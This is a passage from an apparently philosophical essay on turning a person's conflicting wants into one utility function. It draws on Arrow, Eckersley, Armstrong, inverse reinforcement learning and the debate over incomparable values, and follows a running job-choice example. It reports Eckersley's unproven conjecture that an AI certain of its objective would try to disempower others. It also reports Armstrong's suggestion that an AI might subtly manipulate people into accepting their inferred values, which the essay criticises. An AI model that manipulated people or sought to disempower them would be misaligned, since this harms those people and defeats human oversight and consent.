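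*Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem* (Gaertner, 2018) describes a similar dispute about how scientists choose between theories. The philosopher Samir Okasha treated criteria such as accuracy and simplicity as the voters in Arrow's theorem, and suggested using more information than rankings. For example, a scientist can multiply how probable a theory seemed beforehand by how probable it makes the evidence, because both are probabilities. Jacob Stegenga objected that, in most interesting cases, scientists can only rank theories by each criterion and cannot compare the differences.

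Instead of using numbers, Ruth could grade each option as excellent, good, fair or poor for each want, then rank the options by their middle grades. With three wants, this satisfies versions of all Arrow's conditions adapted for grades. But it works only if the grades mean the same thing for every want. If "good" could be a much lower standard for income than for her father, the grades would contain no more usable information than rankings, and a theorem closely related to Arrow's would apply.

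Engineers face the same difficulty when they combine objectives. In *Dynamic Value Alignment Through Preference Aggregation of Multiple Objectives*, Korecki, Dailisan and Carissimo (2023) simulated traffic lights at a junction. A controller that minimised only the number of stops kept one road on red permanently. They therefore trained a separate network for each objective and let approaching drivers vote on how much each objective should count.

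Suppose six drivers vote for fewer stops and four vote for shorter waits. The network for fewer stops gives 0.7 to keeping the lights as they are and 0.3 to switching them, while the network for shorter waits gives them 0.1 and 0.9. If the majority decides, the lights stay as they are. If each objective counts in proportion to its votes, switching wins by 0.54 to 0.46.

To make the networks' outputs comparable, Korecki and colleagues convert them to numbers between 0 and 1 with a formula called softmax. The results still depend on the original units. Softmax turns outputs of 1 and 2 into about 0.27 and 0.73, but 10 and 20 into almost exactly 0 and 1. A change of units could therefore turn a mild preference into a near-veto.

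### Leaving the ranking uncertain

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019), the computer scientist Peter Eckersley argued that machines making high-stakes decisions about people's lives, such as how to allocate medical care, should not always have a complete ranking of outcomes. His argument starts from theorems in population ethics, where plausible principles can together rank outcome A above B, B above C, and C above A.

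For example, making everyone in a small, very happy population slightly happier while adding many people whose lives are barely worth living does not seem to make things worse. If there are enough of these extra people, it seems at least as good for everyone to have equally good lives, at a level only slightly above that of the extra people. Making all these lives a little better would be an improvement, even if they remained barely worth living. Together, these judgements imply that the resulting population is better than the original one. But many people also believe that some population of very happy people is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living. No complete ranking can respect all these judgements.

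Eckersley argues that trying harder to find the right trade-off does not solve the problem. Softened minimums and "parliaments" of moral theories still need an exchange rate between objectives, and the theorems still apply to them. Learning the ranking from people does not help either if that ranking is still complete. He also thinks it would be irresponsible to build one of the conclusions into a machine while people disagree so much about which to accept.

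One of his two alternatives is a *partial order*, which can leave some pairs of options unranked. Suppose Ruth is sure only that her father's scores deserve a weight between 1 and 2, with the other weights at 1. Using her original scores, City and Stay both beat Remote at every weight in that range, but City beats Stay at a weight of 1 and loses to it at 2. A partial order would reject Remote and leave the other two unranked. In *Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, Danan, Gajdos and Tallon prove a version of Harsanyi's theorem for such cases, in which a set of weighted sums replaces the single sum.

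The other alternative is to assign probabilities to the possible rankings. Suppose a machine takes the three results of Ruth's circular vote as requirements: City above Stay, Stay above Remote, and Remote above City. Every complete ranking breaks at least one of them, so the three probabilities of being broken must add up to at least 1, however the machine divides its confidence among the rankings. At least one requirement must therefore have a probability of 1/3 or more of being broken. For a circle of n requirements, that minimum is 1/n. A partial order must leave at least two of the requirements uncertain, because if only one were uncertain, the others would determine it.

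Eckersley acknowledges that it is hard to know what a machine should do when it is uncertain. It could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random or look for a clearly better option, but he thinks none of these is ideal. If the machine does nothing, Ruth's offer expires and she stays. If it asks her, she faces the same question she could not answer. If it acts only when one option is sufficiently likely to be best, somebody has to set the required margin and explain where the probabilities come from.

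A partial order can also lead to a loss over several steps. A machine that treats City and Stay as unranked might move Ruth to the city and later move her back to her old job at lower pay (an income score of 2 instead of 3), because that option is also unranked against City. She would end up worse off than if she had never moved. A machine could avoid this by keeping a record of the options it had already given up, and Eckersley suggests that systems may need to keep such records.

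He further conjectures that a powerful machine that is certain of an open-ended objective would almost always try to disempower others, while one that is uncertain about its objectives would try this only against those who probably threatened a wide range of objectives. He proves neither claim. Even if both are true, they are reasons to make a machine uncertain, but they wouldn't determine what probability it should give each objective.

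### Choosing the rule and the scale

A program could set the scale automatically. Smith and colleagues suggest scaling each objective so that its average distance from zero is 1. For Ruth's original scores, this means dividing income and interest by 5.67 and parent by 4.67, so City beats Stay by 3.39 to 3.34. But removing the lowest-scoring option can change the winner. If the firm withdraws the remote job, which came last, the divisors become 6.5 and 5, and Stay beats City by 3.03 to 2.97. Another common method rescales each want so that its worst available option scores 0 and its best scores 1. This method picks City with or without the remote job.

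Neither method is obviously right. Any attempt to synthesise one utility function from a person's preferences, including Armstrong's, needs some way to put those preferences on one scale. The philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn thought that scientists who agreed on the criteria for a good theory could still weigh them differently, so there was no neutral algorithm for choosing between theories. Ruth has the same problem with her wants. Each of these rules takes a line or two to write, and a computer could apply it instantly, but she would still need reasons, which she can't get from the scores, to prefer one rule to another and to count a point of income as equal to a point of care for her father.

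## What a person's choices leave open about the weights

Ruth's past choices might reveal the weights that her scores leave out. Economists often infer preferences from choices, and AI researchers use a similar method called *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a program infers a person's goals from their behaviour. But the program has to assume how well people pursue what they want, because it can't learn this from the behaviour alone.

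### Opposite values, same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into two parts. A *reward function* says how much the person values each action in each situation. A *planner* turns the reward function into behaviour, so it contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, which many different pairs could produce. Each of these accounts fits everything Ruth does:

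- She values her father's company and interesting work, and pursues them fairly sensibly.
- She values the opposite of these things, but her planner also works in reverse, so the two reversals cancel out.
- She values doing exactly what she does at each moment, and always succeeds.
- She values nothing, and her planner would produce the same behaviour whatever she valued.

Any reward function fits Ruth's behaviour if her planner doesn't use it. Asking her wouldn't help, because her answers are also behaviour, and a Ruth with reversed values and a reversed planner would give the same answers. Watching her for longer wouldn't help either, because Armstrong and Mindermann find the same problem even when they assume that the observer knows what a person would do in every situation.

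A post called *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes a simple agent with the same problem. It presses one button until somebody flips a switch, then presses another until somebody flips the switch back. Perhaps it wants to press the first button and malfunctions when the switch is on, or wants to press the second and malfunctions when the switch is off, or wants to press whichever button the switch selects. Ruth resembles this agent when she leans towards staying after one friend describes the choice and towards leaving after another does.

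Scientists usually prefer the simplest explanation that fits their data. Armstrong and Mindermann examined whether this preference would help, measuring each pair's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. A program that contains any pair fitting Ruth's behaviour can generate that behaviour by running the planner on the reward function. With a few more lines, it can then build an absurd pair, such as one whose planner ignores all values. The shortest program for such a pair is therefore never much longer than the shortest program for any pair that fits. The reversed pair is about as simple as the sensible one, because its program only has to add two minus signs.

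Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible pair is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify the size of every bias in every situation. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. The sensible pair would have to include such details. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and a short theory of human error could prove it wrong. But even if the sensible pair were the shortest, a preference for simplicity would hardly distinguish it from its reverse.

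People often agree when they judge one another's wants and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* about which features of a person are values and which are errors. Nobody could derive these assumptions from behaviour alone.

Even if we rule out the absurd accounts, a normative assumption can change the weights we infer from Ruth's choice. When she first scored the new job against staying, it gained 5 points for interesting work and lost 7 for care. If she stays and is choosing rationally, work counts for less than 1.4 times as much as care. But if she mistakenly counts losses double, she would stay even if work counted twice as much as care, because the gain would seem like 10 and the loss like 14.

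Suppose she would also have refused to move back if she had already been living in the city. No single weight explains both refusals. If counting losses double is an error, the refusals show only that work counts for between 0.7 and 2.8 times as much as care, so either life could be better for her. But if losses really do matter twice as much to her, she was right to refuse both times.

### Answers from different moods

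When AI developers train a model on people's preferences between pairs of answers, a standard method gives each option a utility u and assumes that the probability of someone preferring A to B is

e^u(A) / (e^u(A) + e^u(B))

It then finds the utilities that best fit the judgements. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what happens when the judgements depend on something the data leave out, such as who gave the answer, the standard they used, or their mood. The paper calls this *hidden context*.

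Suppose Ruth is in an ambitious mood 60% of the time and ranks her options City, Stay, Remote. The other 40% of the time she is anxious and ranks them Stay, Remote, City. A program repeatedly shows her two of the options, chosen at random, and records which one she picks but not her mood. The table shows how often she picks the option in each row over each of the others.

| Option | Against City | Against Stay | Against Remote | Total |
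|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Stay | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Remote | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

Ruth prefers City to each of the other options 60% of the time, but the program ranks Stay first. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data and pairs chosen uniformly at random, the learned utilities always rank the options by these totals, which are a form of the Borda count. The fitted utilities would predict that Ruth prefers City to Stay in about 42% of comparisons, but she does so in 60%. The program has therefore settled a conflict between Ruth's moods with a rule that nobody chose. The result also depends on Remote, an option she would never pick. If the program never asked about Remote, City would come first.

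The comparisons also don't show how strongly Ruth prefers one option over another in each mood. Suppose City is better than Stay by 2 points when she is ambitious and worse by 10 when she is anxious. On average, Stay is better by 2.8 points. If City were instead better by 10 and worse by 2, it would be better by 5.2 on average, but Ruth would give the same answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons like these, even with unlimited data. The standard method does get the order right if the hidden context only adds the same kind of random noise to each option independently. Ruth's moods don't do this, because they raise some options relative to others.

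Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on real judgements about chatbot responses. Some people had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one, but the training data did not show which standard applied to which judgement. The researchers then tested the learned utilities on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response.

| Judgements used | Method | Preferred the harmful response | Identified the more helpful response |
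|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Standard | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | Standard | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both | Range of utilities, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

For the last row, the program learned a range of possible utilities for each response and ranked responses by a value near the bottom of that range. This nearly halved the number of harmful choices compared with the standard method, with little loss of helpfulness. A similar program could detect that Ruth's opinion of City varies a lot. But ranking her options by their worst cases would be another combining rule, similar to maximin, and somebody would have to decide that she should be that cautious.

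### Armstrong's procedure

In 2019 Stuart Armstrong proposed a way to build a utility function from one person's conflicting preferences. He explains in a Future of Life Institute interview, *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), that he looks for preferences in the small models of the world that people use when they think. Someone going to the cinema might prefer to take a friend. Her mental model contains little besides the film, herself and the friend. Armstrong calls this a *partial preference*, because it compares situations that differ in one respect and leaves out the rest of the world.

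Armstrong acknowledges that counting these inner judgements as preferences is a normative assumption. The assumption avoids his earlier impossibility result because it relies on what happens inside a person's head as well as on what she does. If Ruth pictures an evening with her father as good, this counts against the account in which she secretly hates the visits.

People have only a few such models in mind at any time, so the AI would also work out how they would respond to short hypothetical questions. Long questions could create new preferences or, as in Ruth's case, make one mood dominate. The AI would record how strongly the person holds each preference and give less weight to preferences about very unusual situations.

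The AI would then need to know what the person's thoughts refer to. Armstrong suggests testing this by prediction. If researchers think a pattern of brain activity represents hunger, it should predict eating. If it predicts sex instead, they have misidentified it. For a vague concept, the AI would look at what the person associates with it. Someone who wants "natural" food may want it to be healthy, traditional and non-polluting, and these ideas are easier to apply in an unfamiliar world than "natural" is.

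Next, the AI would group similar preferences and extend each group to situations the person has never considered. A fear of being mugged in a particular alley might become a general dislike of violence and theft. The AI would then *normalise* the preferences, or put them on one scale, and combine them. By default, it would add up preferences about the world. Armstrong thinks preferences about what kind of person to be are more fragile, so the AI would combine those using a *smooth minimum*, which gives the most influence to whichever preference is least satisfied.

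People also have *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about their preferences, such as wanting to be more generous. These would raise or lower the weights of the preferences they refer to. Some meta-preferences concern the procedure itself and could change how the AI combines everything else. For example, a philosopher might want her values to fit a simple theory. The procedure produces a utility function for a particular person at a particular time. Armstrong wants a utility function because he expects other kinds of preferences to drift, or to depend on the order in which a person encounters her options.

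The procedure should remove preferences that rest on false beliefs. If a man wants to date a woman only because he wrongly thinks it would make him happy and respected, the AI would keep his desire for happiness and respect but steer him away from her. The procedure would not make him a better person, though, so if he is selfish, his utility function will be selfish too.

### The sorting robot

Armstrong illustrated these steps with an imaginary robot that sorts red cubes and blue eggs into bins. The robot prefers a cube in the cube bin to a cube in the egg bin with a weight of 20, the cube bin to the floor with a weight of 12, and the floor to the egg bin with a weight of 12. These weights conflict because the two preferences involving the floor add up to 24 instead of 20.

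Let a cube be worth x in the cube bin, 0 on the floor and −x in the egg bin. The procedure looks for the x that fits the three preferences with the least error, and stronger preferences count for more. Armstrong's result matches the x that minimises

20(2x − 20)² + 12(x − 12)² + 12(x − 12)²

which is about 10.46. The robot cares less about eggs, with weights of 17, 9 and 9, and the same calculation gives 8.60.

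The robot also has a meta-preference, with a weight of 1, for treating cubes and eggs alike. This lowers each cube weight by 1 and raises each egg weight by 1, which brings the values closer together, to about 9.84 for cubes and 9.22 for eggs. Another meta-preference, with a weight of 2, opposes any preference that has nothing to do with bins. It eliminates two weak preferences, with weights of 2 and 1, about a conveyor belt.

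Armstrong then gives the robot an object with twenty flat faces that is nearly as round as an egg but has edges like a cube. It is purple, halfway between red and blue. Sharp edges are this robot's strongest association with cubes after colour, so it treats the object as a cube. A robot with different associations might treat it as an egg.

The arithmetic works because Armstrong gave the robot its weights. A machine working for Ruth would have to find Ruth's weights in her head and choose a formula for reconciling them. If the formula ignored the strength of each preference when adding up the errors, the robot's cube value would change to 10.67. The change hardly matters for cubes, but a similar one could reverse a close decision between City and Stay.

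### Bacon and slimness

An earlier post by Armstrong, *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, considers someone who likes bacon and wants to stay slim. Given suitable normative assumptions, an AI could tell that he has both wants, because he sometimes eats bacon but also feels sad when he gains weight and takes steps to keep himself from eating bacon. The AI multiplies the satisfaction of each want by that want's weight and adds the results.

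Armstrong expects sums like this to produce compromises. Suppose the man eats bacon at a share x of his breakfasts, which satisfies his want for bacon to the degree √x and his want to be slim to the degree √(1 − x). If bacon has a weight of 0.6 and slimness 0.4, the weighted sum is highest when x is about 0.69. A meta-preference for long-term goals might reverse the weights, which would lower the best x to about 0.31. But the sum favors a compromise only because each further breakfast spent on a want adds less satisfaction than the one before. If the degrees were x and 1 − x, the sum would be highest when he ate bacon every morning under the first weights, and when he never ate it under the reversed ones.

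A meta-preference can also reduce a want without reversing it. If the man decides he isn't worried about his weight, his want to be slim may fall to zero, but this doesn't mean he wants to be fat.

Armstrong then adds liposuction, which would let the man have both bacon and slimness. The man has never thought about it, so if somebody tells him that lazy people use it to cheat, he will oppose it, but if he hears that efficient people use it to save effort, he won't mind. The AI would therefore average over possible futures in which he has formed an opinion without its undue influence. Armstrong acknowledges that he has not defined which futures count, and calls this a critical problem. Until somebody solves it, the weight on avoiding liposuction depends on whoever chooses the futures.

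The same averaging can also remove a want that the man sincerely holds today. If the AI predicts that he will find slimming unpleasant, give up and accept his size, it will give slimness a low weight from the start. Ruth might object if a machine gave less weight to her father because it predicted that she would get used to his absence.

### Adequate, not elegant

Some philosophers hope that people can resolve conflicts among their preferences by revising them until they agree with one another and with their meta-preferences, a state called *reflective equilibrium*. Armstrong distrusts this because simple preferences reach it most easily. A person who cared about nothing would be in perfect equilibrium. Reflective equilibrium also requires only that a person endorse the preferences she ends up with, so she could move a long way from her original values before reaching it. If people with very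 different values all ended up with the same preferences, Armstrong would suspect that the process had discarded much of what they cared about. He considers that loss a greater danger than an untidy result.

He aims instead for an *adequate* result. It must avoid anything the person would now consider a disaster, and it must give each of her strong preferences a strong influence unless her other preferences weigh heavily against it. Reasonable changes to the procedure may produce different utility functions, but he hopes all of them will be acceptable.

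This is a sensible goal for a powerful AI that might otherwise ruin everyone's life. It is less useful to Ruth, because she probably wouldn't consider any of her three options a disaster. With her original scores, adding up her wants favours City, while a strict minimum favours Remote. The choice could therefore depend on whether her want to care for her father is about the world or about being a good daughter, and it is probably about both. Armstrong says that how a person's preferences combine should ultimately be determined by the exchange rates in her own head, which are the rates Ruth has been looking for.

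Armstrong thinks preferences that conflict, change or respond to manipulation are relatively easy to deal with, and that the hard cases are those in which a person's concepts no longer fit the situation. He imagines a species bred to want to be slaves, although its members don't enjoy it. People normally object to slavery because it is involuntary and makes the slaves miserable, so they may have no settled view about this case. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he compares such failures to the disappearance of the ether from physics, when scientists had to fit their old results into a new framework. Ruth faces a milder version if she asks whether daily video calls and a paid visitor would count as looking after her father.

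### Objections and replies

One commenter on the proposal valued positive conscious experiences but had no idea how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having one. Armstrong had suggested that standard machine learning could extend such preferences to new situations, but the commenter thought this would require solving a hard philosophical problem. Armstrong replied that the difficulty lay in the earlier step of finding out what a person's concepts refer to, and agreed that standard machine learning could not yet do this. This is a major concession because every later step depends on that one.

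Armstrong had also argued that even a rough version of the utility function would avoid obvious disasters. For example, a clever AI would realise that people don't want to live in total loneliness just because relationships sometimes hurt. A critic pointed out that the AI's intelligence can't make the procedure reliable if it runs separately and only its finished utility function is given to the AI. Armstrong answered that he was describing an AI that knows the ideal procedure and tries to approximate it. When the critic asked why anyone should trust the ideal procedure, Armstrong said that much of his proposal argued for it, but that more research was needed.

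The same critic worried that the procedure assumes there are no moral facts independent of what people prefer. If maximising happiness were the correct morality, the procedure might still devote only a small part of the universe to it. Armstrong considers such facts unlikely, but said he would defer to anyone with compelling reasons to believe in them. Strong evidence for them could also enter the procedure by changing what people prefer. The critic added that many people have terrible meta-preferences. Armstrong replied that in those cases he would give more weight to their ordinary preferences. That may be wise, but then Armstrong sets some of the weights instead of the person.

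People may also reject the result just because a machine is telling them what they really want. Armstrong suggested involving them in building the utility function, and perhaps letting the AI subtly manipulate them into accepting it if everyone was confident that it was safe. Another commenter asked why the AI shouldn't just let people change the function, since they would trust it less if they discovered the manipulation. That policy seems better, because if the AI manipulates Ruth into agreeing with its weights, her agreement is no longer evidence that the weights were right.

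### Learning weights in 2026

Two recent papers describe attempts to learn people's weights directly. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) splits the task into two steps. Experts first compare options by one value at a time, and a program learns from these comparisons to score the options on each value. The program then observes an agent's choices and learns how much weight the agent gives each value.

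They give the example of a driver choosing between two routes. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, while the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability gets −5.6 for the city and −5.4 for the motorway. She takes the motorway, although the city route scores better on efficiency, which matters more to her. An observer who knew the scores could infer from this choice only that she gives efficiency less than about 2.67 times the weight of sustainability. Her choices between other routes would narrow the range.

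To make this work, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues assume that:

- somebody has already listed the relevant values;
- everyone understands each value in roughly the same way;
- each agent adds up the values with fixed weights, none of them negative;
- agents choose rationally according to those weights.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an assumption like the last one is necessary. It rules out the reversed Ruth, but also the Ruth who mistakenly counts losses double. The program would conclude from that second Ruth's refusal to leave that work counts for less than 1.4 times as much as care, even if the true figure was 2. Assuming fixed weights also excludes the Nash product, maximin and any other rule that isn't a weighted sum.

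*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to many people at once. Each person says which of two courses of action is better on each value and which is better overall. A program then sorts people into groups and learns one set of weights for each group. It looks for groups whose weights reproduce their members' answers and which differ clearly from one another, so that a few groups are enough to describe a society.

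This version lets people weigh values differently, but it still needs a list of values, near-agreement about what they mean, and weighted sums. It also assumes that one set of weights is good enough for everyone in a group. Because it assigns each person to a single group, it would merge Ruth's ambitious and anxious answers unless somebody recorded her two moods as separate people. In that case it could learn weights for each mood, but somebody would still have to decide how much each mood should count.

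Asking about each value separately provides information that choices alone leave out. If Ruth says that City is worse for her father and more interesting, the program no longer has to infer which option serves which want. But both papers test their methods only in simulations, where agents can have exactly the kind of weights the programs are designed to find. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues leave to future work how well such weights represent real people's decisions.

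## Whether the right weights exist before the choice

A program can learn Ruth's weights from her choices or answers only if she already has some. If she has no exchange rate between interesting work and care for her father until she decides about the job, no amount of data will let the program find one beforehand. Philosophers have a well-known argument that some choices are like this.

### A small rise in pay

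Suppose someone compares a career as a clarinettist with a career as a lawyer and judges that neither is better. The music career then pays ten dollars more. It is now slightly better than it was, but it still doesn't seem better than the legal career. The example comes from the philosopher Chang, and Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, quote it in order to resist its conclusion. Philosophers call this the *small-improvement argument*. Applied to Ruth, it goes:

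- City is not better than Stay, and Stay is not better than City.
- City with slightly higher pay is better than City.
- City with slightly higher pay is not better than Stay.
- Therefore, City and Stay are not equally good.

The conclusion follows because if City and Stay were equally good, anything better than City would also be better than Stay, just as an extra gram tips scales that balance exactly. A slight improvement to City doesn't settle Ruth's choice, so no single pair of numbers can represent it, since two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

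The logic seems valid, so the argument depends on whether the first and third premises are true of real choices. In *Value Incommensurability*, Andersson and Herlitz mention a case similar to Ruth's. During the Second World War, a student of the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre had to choose between caring for his elderly mother in France and joining the French forces in England. Andersson and Herlitz doubt that studying the options or asking experts would have told him which duty mattered more.

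A program could still represent such a choice with a partial order, in which the weight for her father can be anywhere between 1 and 2. On Ruth's original scores, City leads Stay by 2 points at one end of the range and trails by 6 at the other. A pay rise worth 0.1 points raises City's score at every weight, but City still beats Stay at some weights and loses at others. A rise worth more than 6 points would put City ahead at every weight. Philosophers disagree about what such a range means, and so about whether anyone but Ruth could pick a weight from it.

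### Options on a par

Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues that besides being better, worse or equally good, one option can be *on a par* with another. Options on a par are comparable, although neither is better and they are not equally good.

Chang uses the chaining argument to show that they are comparable. It starts by cutting the salary of the city job a little at a time until the job pays almost nothing. This final version is clearly worse than staying, so Ruth can compare the two. Chang thinks that a small change in one respect can't make comparable options incomparable. If so, each better-paid version must also be comparable with staying, including the original job. Elson (2014) objects in *Heaps and Chains* that the argument relies on the vagueness of "comparable with". Similar reasoning would prove that a heap of sand remains a heap after someone has removed nearly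 all of it, one grain at a time. *Parity and Comparability* also disputes the argument.

Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that intervals cannot represent parity, so two options are not on a par just because their ranges of value overlap. Ruth's scores show one difficulty with intervals. As the weight for her father goes from 1 to 2, City's total goes from 19 to 20 and Stay's from 17 to 26. With the small pay rise, City's total goes from 19.1 to 20.1. That range overlaps with the old one, so a program that compared only the ranges would not rank City with the pay rise above City without it, even though more pay is better. The program has to compare the options at each weight separately.

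In a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's book, Chang explains that a person whose options are on a par can either *commit* to some feature of one option, which creates a new reason to choose it, or *drift*, which means choosing an option for reasons she already had, without committing to any of them. If Ruth commits to being the person her father relies on, his care counts for more in her life than it did before, and staying may now be better for her. A researcher who studied her ten years later might find a clear weight on her father's care, but would be wrong to assume that it existed when she decided.

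Chang supports this view by imagining a world in which people always see immediately which option is best, or that two are equally good. People there would only have to follow instructions, and nobody would ever determine for herself what she had most reason to do. The same would be true if finding the best option took hard work, because the answer would still exist before anyone looked for it. This explains why someone might want some options to be on a par, but the fact that this would make the world better in some way is weak evidence that any are.

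If Chang is right, Ruth's own weighing is indispensable whenever she settles a choice by committing. A machine could determine that her options are on a par and pick one, but it could not commit on her behalf. However, not every hard choice involves a commitment. If Ruth chooses to stay because her father is frail and her friends live nearby, but doesn't commit herself to either of these features of staying, she has drifted. In that case, a machine that picked for her would have taken away only the opportunity to commit, since she made no commitment. Broome, in another chapter of the book, adds that people who have made commitments can still face choices that those commitments don't settle.

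The philosopher Joseph Raz gives a different reason why some weights may be missing. As Andersson and Herlitz describe his view, part of being in some relationships is refusing to treat them as exchangeable for money. Someone who named a price for an evening with his wife would show that he lacked the kind of marriage he claimed to have. On this view, Ruth's failure to say how much salary would make up for losing an evening with her father may be part of being a good daughter. But she could refuse to name a price and still take the job, so her refusal doesn't settle the choice.

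### Vagueness

Broome explains the small-improvement argument without a fourth relation. He thinks that "better than" is vague, as "redder than" is. In a series of colours that runs from pure red to bluish purple, the pure red is definitely redder than a reddish orange, and the bluish purple definitely isn't. Some colours in between are neither definitely redder than the orange nor definitely not redder.

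On one analysis of vagueness, a statement is definitely true if it is true under every acceptable way of making its vague words precise. In Ruth's case, each weight between 1 and 2 could be one way of making "better" precise. City is better than Stay if the weight is below 1.25 and worse if it is above, so it is neither definitely better nor definitely worse. A pay rise worth 2 points would move the boundary to 1.5. City would still not be definitely better, but the case for it would be stronger, which fits Broome's view that there are degrees in between.

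Broome tests his account on a case in which two successive choices leave a person worse off. Partial orders also allow this kind of loss. Suppose Ruth turns down the city job on Monday, then accepts it on Friday when the firm offers it again with lower pay, worth half a point less. She now has a worse job than she could have had on Monday. Refusing the first offer was right only if the weight for her father was at least 1.25, and accepting the second was right only if that weight was at most about 1.19. No weight meets both conditions, so she definitely made at least one mistake, although there may be no answer to which choice was wrong.

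Chang disagrees, because people can reasonably change direction even when they lose something by it. If Ruth committed herself to her work between Monday and Friday, a single weight no longer describes both decisions. But if only the offer changed, Broome's verdict seems right. A program given only the two choices could not determine whether Ruth had made a new commitment or only the offer had changed.

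Chang also objects that people can settle a vague question by deciding where to draw the line, but can't settle a hard choice that way. If friends disagree about whether the actor Jason Statham is bald, they can agree on a definition and have nothing left to discuss. If Ruth simply declares that her father's care has a weight of 1.3, she will still wonder whether to go. Dorr and colleagues reply that vague questions about value can feel just as unsettled. In a long series of careers, each slightly better than the last, it is vague where the good ones begin. Drawing an arbitrary line doesn't seem to settle that question either, although almost everyone would accept that "good career" is vague.

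This reply is fairly persuasive. If the gap in Ruth's values is only vagueness, a machine could use any weight in the range without definitely getting her values wrong. It could therefore make the choice for her, provided it used the same weight each time and she did not mind who chose. But it would first have to learn the range, which might itself have vague edges.

### Ignorance and full comparability

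Another explanation is that Ruth has an exact weight but doesn't know it. Suppose the true weight for her father is 1.26. With the original offer, Stay is better by less than a tenth of a point, and a pay rise worth 0.1 points would make City better. She wouldn't notice which option was better in either case, just as she might not notice which of two nearly equal parcels was heavier. If this is right, her weighing is an imperfect measurement, and a more accurate instrument could replace it. Armstrong and Mindermann's result would still apply, so the instrument would need normative assumptions as well as data.

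Chang finds it hard to believe that there is always an exact truth about whether one more dollar makes a career in banking better than one in interior design. It seems unlikely that a lifetime of experience gave Ruth a weight accurate to two decimal places. Still, the small-improvement argument cannot rule this out, because its third premise relies on how the options seem to her.

Dorr and colleagues go further and argue that gaps of the kind Chang describes are impossible. They defend the principle that if it makes sense to assess two things for some quality, one of them has at least as much of it as the other. They rely on how people reason with comparisons. Someone who learns that Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's will conclude that Kyle's is better. This inference would sometimes fail if the papers could be on a par, but it seems valid for every quality, even one with a made-up name.

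They also appeal to the principle that a good career is better than one that isn't good. Imagine a series of careers that starts with a bad one and ends with a good one, in which each career is neither better than, worse than nor equal to the next. Somewhere in the series, a career that isn't good must be followed by one that is. The principle implies that the second is better, which contradicts the assumption that neither is better. *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson, 2024) replies to the arguments based on this principle and defends the possibility of incomparable options.

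Dorr and colleagues explain why the small-improvement argument is tempting by pointing to the odd things people say about borderline cases. Someone who says that a man with thinning hair isn't bald, but isn't not bald either, means only that he isn't definitely one or the other. Similarly, a person who says that neither career is better may mean that neither is definitely better. She may also compare the careers roughly at first, as a hiring committee does when it calls two CVs equally good, and then switch to a finer standard when somebody mentions the ten dollars.

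In a companion paper, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl conclude that everyone has complete preferences and that there is almost always one thing a person ought to do. Their principle would guarantee that Ruth has a complete ranking of her options, but it would give a programmer writing her utility function no way to find that ranking. This is because they explain hard cases by vagueness, so one of her options can be at least as good as the other without it being definite which. Their main evidence also concerns the logic of comparative words, and it is weaker evidence about what is in Ruth's head, where a program would have to find the weights.

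### Judgement without a rule

Even if Ruth always had a definite answer, she might be unable to put it in a rule. The philosopher John McDowell argued in *Virtue and Reason* (1979) that nobody can codify good judgement. However carefully a wise person wrote down her outlook, applying the rules mechanically would sometimes seem wrong to her. The rule that gave landowners control of everything above their land failed in this way once there were aeroplanes.

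McDowell uses an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil learns to write a series by adding 2 and gets every number right up to 1,000, but then writes 1,004 and 1,008 and insists that he is carrying on in the same way. Everything he wrote earlier fits both the rule his teacher meant and the one he is following. McDowell concludes that people agree about how to go on because they share a sense of what matters and what counts as similar, and that no formula could replace this shared sense.

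McDowell also thinks that some reasons *silence* others instead of outweighing them. Suppose Ruth's father collapses while she is on the phone to the new firm. The salary would then stop counting at all, so his need wouldn't have to outweigh it. A weighted sum gives the salary the same weight whatever else is happening. An engineer could add an exception for emergencies, but would then have to define an emergency, and McDowell would expect any definition to have exceptions.

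However, a computer may be able to carry out a process that nobody can state as a rule. Programs recognise faces well, even though people can't state the rule by which they recognise a friend's face. McDowell's target is a set of principles that someone could apply without sharing the outlook behind them, and a network with billions of learned parameters isn't such a set. If Ruth's judgement depends only on physical processes in her brain, a sufficiently detailed program could presumably reproduce it, including the silencing.

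Testing the program would then raise the same difficulty as the pupil did. As with short rules, two networks might fit all of Ruth's past judgements but disagree about the job, and the tester couldn't use a written rule to decide which had learned her outlook. The tester would have to ask Ruth, or someone who judges as she does. McDowell's argument therefore allows for a substitute, but it suggests that a person with good judgement would have to check it.

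### Preferences that depend on the question

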